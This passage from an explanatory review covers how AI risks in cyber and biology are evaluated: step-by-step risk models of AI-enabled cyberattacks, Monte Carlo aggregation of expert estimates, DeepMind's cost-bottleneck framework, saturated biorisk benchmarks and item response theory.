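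Righetti's plan works only if a company can still restrict the model after releasing it. That isn't possible with downloadable models, which trailed closed ones by four to seven months in AISI's cyber tests. If the gap is similar in biology, a trial of the best closed model could give warning of what downloadable models will soon make possible, but only if its results came out before those models caught up. Active Site's participants did their laboratory work in the summer of 2025, and the paper appeared the following year.

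## Estimating risk step by step, and choosing what to test

When a trial would come too late or be unsafe, evaluators can build a risk model. They split a harmful activity into steps, estimate how much AI changes each one, and combine the estimates. Risk models are the AI evaluation method most like the economists' task models, though they estimate harm instead of wages.

*Hacking with AI* (2024), an early attempt by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, considers whether generative AI can help hackers separately for each phase of attack and type of attacker. That is better than asking about hackers in general, because AI could help a beginner in one phase and an expert in another. But this breakdown alone doesn't show how much more damage to expect. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues tried to calculate the increase for nine types of cyberattack by estimating the number of actors, their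 attempts, their chance of success and the damage, with and without AI.

### From benchmark scores to yearly damage

Each of the nine scenarios combines one type of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 to the top cyber unit of a leading state. Murray and colleagues first estimated the yearly damage if AI gave attackers no real help. They used public figures and past cases, and had a specialist review each scenario. Attackers rarely publish their failures, so even this baseline relies heavily on guesswork.

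The chance of success comes from the steps:

chance of success = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given step n − 1)

Each estimate assumes that the attacker has completed the previous step. Attackers who get that far are probably better than average, so multiplying each step's success rate among all attackers would make the whole attack look harder than it is.

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers used two benchmarks, one of hacking exercises and one of real software flaws. They asked experts to imagine an AI that could solve a particular exercise and every easier one, then to estimate each input again. Human experts did this for only one scenario, in which a gang of about ten professionals breaks into a small or medium-sized company, locks its data and demands a ransom. Nine of the 43 people invited took part. Each made 50 estimates, one for each of ten inputs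 at five levels of AI ability, and gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again.

Some answers suggest how hard this was. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every exercise on one input. Experts far from the group average should usually be less certain. Some gave wider ranges, but others hardly adjusted theirs.

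For the other eight scenarios, a language model simulated five kinds of expert, such as a malware analyst. On the one scenario that humans also estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight scenarios could therefore be far off.

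### How doubt carries through to the total

Murray and colleagues used Monte Carlo simulation rather than multiplying ten best guesses, which would hide how unsure the experts were and compound their errors. Someone who is 20% too high on each of ten inputs gets a total about six times too high. In the simulation, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each input from that expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The resulting spread of possible damages reflects the experts' uncertainty, but the method can't correct a mistake they all share.

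For the ransomware scenario, the spread of human estimates was so lopsided that the average lay above the middle half of the results. A few very high estimates strongly influenced the headline figure.

The width of a range can also change the average. For quantities, the researchers used this formula:

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

In an invented example, the baseline estimate is 10 attackers, with a range of 5 to 100 and an average of about 24. An estimator then thinks AI raises the number to 12, with a range of 8 to 16 and an average of 12. Comparing the averages makes AI appear to halve the number of attackers, even though the best guess went up.

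### What the estimates suggest about skilled attackers

This effect probably distorted the results for some of the most capable attackers. The AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by an amateur. It lowered the expected damage in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. In both cases the simulated experts thought AI tools could hinder the attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline. Murray and colleagues believe both the hindrance and the narrower ranges lowered the estimates, so the result is poor evidence that AI makes expert attackers less effective.

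The human experts' reasons are more informative than the numbers. One argument was that an established ransomware gang already has the skills it needs, so AI would add little. Another was that AI could help weaker gangs catch up, which would raise the average even if the strongest gangs gained nothing. Skilled attackers also have less room to improve at steps they usually complete already.

The experts also disagreed about whether AI would bring in new gangs. Many ransomware criminals work as affiliates of an established group, and one such group asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin, which a newcomer would still need even if AI wrote better code. Some experts expected newcomers to work alone with old, freely available code, while others doubted that victims would pay a gang without a reputation.

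To find out which input mattered most, Murray and colleagues compared the logarithms of the changes. When all the changes are increases, the formula is:

share of input i = ln(multiplier of input i) / ln(multiplier of total risk)

If AI doubles the number of actors and makes each attempt 1.5 times as likely to succeed, total risk triples. The extra actors account for 63% of the change and the higher success rate for 37%. No input dominated across all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. In the simulated experts' estimates, limited infrastructure and the risk of detection would keep attackers from trying much more often. If those estimates are right, AI may save established offenders a lot of time without causing a matching rise in attacks.

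Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They estimated a considerably higher risk from an AI that could solve every exercise in both benchmarks. Agents have improved so much since then that this higher estimate may now be the better guide.

### Cheaper attacks or likelier ones

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's method for finding where AI reduces the time and money an attack takes. The team reviewed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack to track. Ten of Google's security experts estimated the working days and money that each phase of 13 major past attacks would take without AI. A phase counts as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the total.

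This definition works well for studying how AI speeds up experts. If AI cuts a phase from 40 working days to four, an attack that took 100 days takes 64. But the estimates assume that the work is done by a typical Google security expert, who can presumably do every phase. A phase that takes the expert two days would not count as a bottleneck, even if it were the only phase a novice could not do.

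*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on the chance of success than on cost, partly because the chance of success may apply to more kinds of risk. It is also the better measure of whether AI lets more people carry out an activity. Cost still matters to offenders who want a profit, since even an attack that always works may be too expensive to be worth trying.

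The DeepMind team concluded that AI mainly gave attackers more speed and scale. That conclusion applies to early 2025, when the model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of 50 exercises.

### Questions that no longer tell models apart

Both approaches rely on tests of what AI can do, and a test stops being useful once every new model passes it. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, this happened quickly to all publicly described benchmarks for biological risk, including ones designed to measure practical laboratory skills.

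In a RAND study, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks are no longer informative, but a harder set still separates the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks. An overall score can hide such gains. If two models both solve the 90 easy questions on a 100-question test, but the older one solves two of the other ten and the newer one solves eight, the score rises only from 92 to 98.

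The study used item response theory, a method from the testing of people. In a common version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. Researchers estimate all three from many models' answers to many questions. The table shows an invented example with a = 2 and two models with abilities 1 and 2.

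| Difficulty of the question | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (very easy) | 99.8% | 99.97% | 0.2 |
| 1.5 (between the two models) | 27% | 73% | 46 |
| 5 (very hard) | 0.03% | 0.25% | 0.2 |

Only the middle question helps much in telling which model is better. A few such questions can replace a long test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which covers 192 language models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, reports that 1% to 3% of the questions were enough to predict performance.

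The method could also improve the risk models. Murray and colleagues had a language model help rank the 47 tasks in one benchmark by difficulty. The best AI system at the time had solved five of them, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. To get a single level of ability, they added up the ranks and treated the system as if it could solve the 14 easiest tasks. Difficulty estimates based on many models' actual answers would be more reliable, though a single scale may not describe a system with such uneven results.

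Item response theory can't show whether a question is relevant to harm. A question about an obscure protein might perfectly separate stronger models from weaker ones without showing whether a novice could finish a dangerous project.

### Dependent inputs, missing routes and agents

Most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) say this assumption is rarely justified. Checking every pair of inputs for a relationship is a lot of work, because five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45.

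Murray and colleagues allow for some links between steps, but they still multiply the number of attackers by an average success rate. Unskilled newcomers lower that average, so the experts would have to adjust it whenever they expect AI to bring in more people, which they may not think to do.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose Bayesian networks that represent more of these links. In such a network, each factor's probability depends on the factors that feed into it. This requires more guesswork, since a factor that depends on five yes-or-no conditions can need 32 separate estimates. Standard networks also can't directly represent feedback, such as defenders responding to a new attack and attackers then changing their methods.

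New routes are harder to include. Murray and colleagues kept the work manageable by leaving out scenarios they considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. But if AI made such an attack possible, it would be one of the clearest cases of deskilling. Multipliers wouldn't capture it either, because a hundred times zero attacks is still zero. Each scenario also follows a single path, so it would miss an easier way around a difficult step.

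Other simplifications push the estimates up. The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities and that defenders don't improve. Nobody knows whether these errors roughly cancel out.

Agents can carry out several steps in a row, so multiplying their success rates on steps tested separately can mislead. The result can be too low if agents repair their own mistakes, or too high if a small early error spoils everything after it. When an agent can handle a series of steps alone, its measured success rate on the whole series is better evidence than the product of separate estimates.

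### Choosing the next test

A rough risk model can still help evaluators decide what to test. Suppose they believe that the chance of success is between 0.85 and 0.95 at one step and between 0.02 and 0.5 at another. Finding the exact figure for the first step could change the overall estimate by at most about 12%, while finding it for the second could change the estimate by up to 25-fold. As in the example of the novice with one hard step, whether the activity is within reach depends mostly on the second step. To save time, Murray and colleagues didn't ask for new estimates of inputs that already had at least an 85% chance of success.

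The most important uncertainty may be about something no benchmark measures. Murray and colleagues had no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, so the experts had to guess from AI results on hacking exercises. They disagreed, for example, about whether an AI that does well on those exercises would also be good at negotiating a ransom. A new test of persuasion would probably have reduced that uncertainty more than another set of coding problems.

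Evaluators should also estimate risk separately for newcomers and established offenders, and include some scenarios in which the baseline is close to zero. Because those scenarios have almost no baseline to multiply, evaluators need to estimate directly how many people could succeed with AI. Where an agent can do most of the work, they should test the whole activity on a safe stand-in and then find out which tasks still need a person.

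Measuring the baseline is urgent. Jackson and colleagues warn that data on attacks without AI will become harder to find as criminals routinely use AI. Incident records often don't show whether AI was involved, and different sources report very different losses for similar events. Evaluators may eventually have to pay people to attempt tasks without AI for comparison.

Numerical forecasts can at least be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses barely change, the modelers have to find out which input was wrong. A prediction that AI will "significantly" help attackers is much harder to disprove. Cybercrime happens often enough to check numerical forecasts this way, but biological attacks are too rare.
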